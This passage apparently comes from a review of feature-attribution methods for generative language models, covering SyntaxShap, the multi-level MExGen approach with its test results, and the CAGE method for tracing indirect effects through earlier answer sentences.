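LIME did no better than random rankings with either model, and neither did Partition SHAP with Mistral, so beating them in this test means little. The comparison with ordinary Shapley values is more informative, because SyntaxShap roughly matched them with far fewer runs. That makes SyntaxShap a reasonable shortcut, but the results for general statements give little reason to think that grammar makes the scores more faithful.

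Amara and colleagues also excluded every sentence in which the tokeniser split a word, because a dependency tree has one node per word. For future work, they suggest giving each piece its own node. The next token could still be the first piece of a longer word, and SyntaxShap would then explain only that piece. The method also depends on an automatic parser, which makes mistakes and is less accurate in languages other than English. The tests used single sentences of 5 to 20 tokens, much shorter than most prompts.

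### From paragraphs down to words

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed MExGen for long prompts, such as an article to summarise. It starts with large units and splits only the important ones:

1. Divide the prompt into paragraphs or sentences, and set aside parts that need no score, such as punctuation or fixed instructions.
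2. Score every unit by deleting units and running the model.
3. Choose a few units with the highest scores and split them into phrases or words.
4. Score the new mixture of large and small units in the same way.

For example, at ten runs per unit, an article of 300 words in 15 sentences of equal length would take 3,000 runs to score by word and 150 to score by sentence. If MExGen then splits the two highest-scoring sentences into words, it has 13 sentences and 40 words to score, which takes another 530 runs, for a total of 680.

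The second step can use leave-one-out or one of two variants of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. C-LIME keeps the prompts close to the original by deleting only a few units at a time, and it limits the number of model runs to a small multiple of the number of units. L-SHAP varies a unit's neighbours instead of the whole text.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about a passage. They removed the top-scored units, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for three of their eight combinations of data set and model (higher is better):

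| Data and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Partition SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat Partition SHAP in seven of the eight combinations, and the middle row is the exception. Partition SHAP groups tokens by its own rules, so the comparison mixes the effect of the units with the effect of the algorithm. But leave-one-out, the simplest of the three MExGen algorithms, came close to the other two, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the units and the gradual splitting. The algorithm can matter too, since on the XSUM summaries C-LIME clearly beat a standard version of LIME that used the same units and the same number of runs.

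The target made a large difference to the rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the log probability of the original answer, averaged over its tokens, with five measures of similarity between answers. On the XSUM summaries, the ranking based on log probability had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the others, while some of the similarity rankings had correlations above 0.9 with each other. The researchers recommend log probability where it is available, because its rankings held up best when they changed the measure used for testing.

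The 88 machine-learning practitioners in a survey judged differently. 57% thought that explanations based on BERTScore, one of the similarity measures, better reflected how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose log probability. The participants saw only the text, the summary and the highlights, so their answers show which explanation looked more convincing.

Asking the model to rank the parts of its own prompt takes less computation. On XSUM, the ranking by Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, had an area of 9.5, about half of MExGen's 18.9 to 19.0 with log probability as the target. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, came closer to MExGen on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, where its ranking had an area of 13.5 and MExGen's had 13.5 to 14.1.

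MExGen's gradual splitting can miss important words because it splits only the sentences with the highest scores. It does not split sentences whose words cancel out, such as the one with "unwatchable" and "lovely", or sentences that counted strongly against the answer. With leave-one-out, two sentences that state the same fact may both score close to zero, and MExGen would then split neither. A user who suspects such a case can choose the sentences to split by hand.

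### Answers that build on earlier steps

Long answers are also harder to explain because the model generates each sentence from its earlier output as well as the prompt. In an arithmetic problem, the final sentence may depend mostly on an intermediate result, which in turn depends on the prompt. Methods that measure only the prompt's direct effect on the final sentence miss this indirect effect.

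The attribution-graph study of 2025 traces such indirect effects with a method called CAGE. For each sentence the model writes, CAGE scores the effect of every earlier sentence in the prompt or the answer. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose that, for the final answer, prompt sentence A scores 0.3 and an intermediate step scores 0.7. For that step, A scores 0.2 and prompt sentence B scores 0.8. The total for A is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the total for B is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, though B would score 0 if only direct effects counted.

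When CAGE averages token scores into sentence scores, long sentences are at the same disadvantage as words with many pieces. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores 0.60 and the rest score zero, the sentence gets only 0.03.

In tests on four models, CAGE explanations beat explanations based on direct effects in all 120 comparisons that deleted the top-scored sentences. Another test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in and measured what share of the relevant sentences received roughly equal credit. When the explainer hid whole sentences, this share rose from 0.24 to 0.42 for the smaller Llama model. But this test assumes that the model relies on all the relevant sentences about equally, which may not be true. The deletion tests don't need this assumption, and they showed a smaller improvement, averaging 11% to 16% depending on the data and models.
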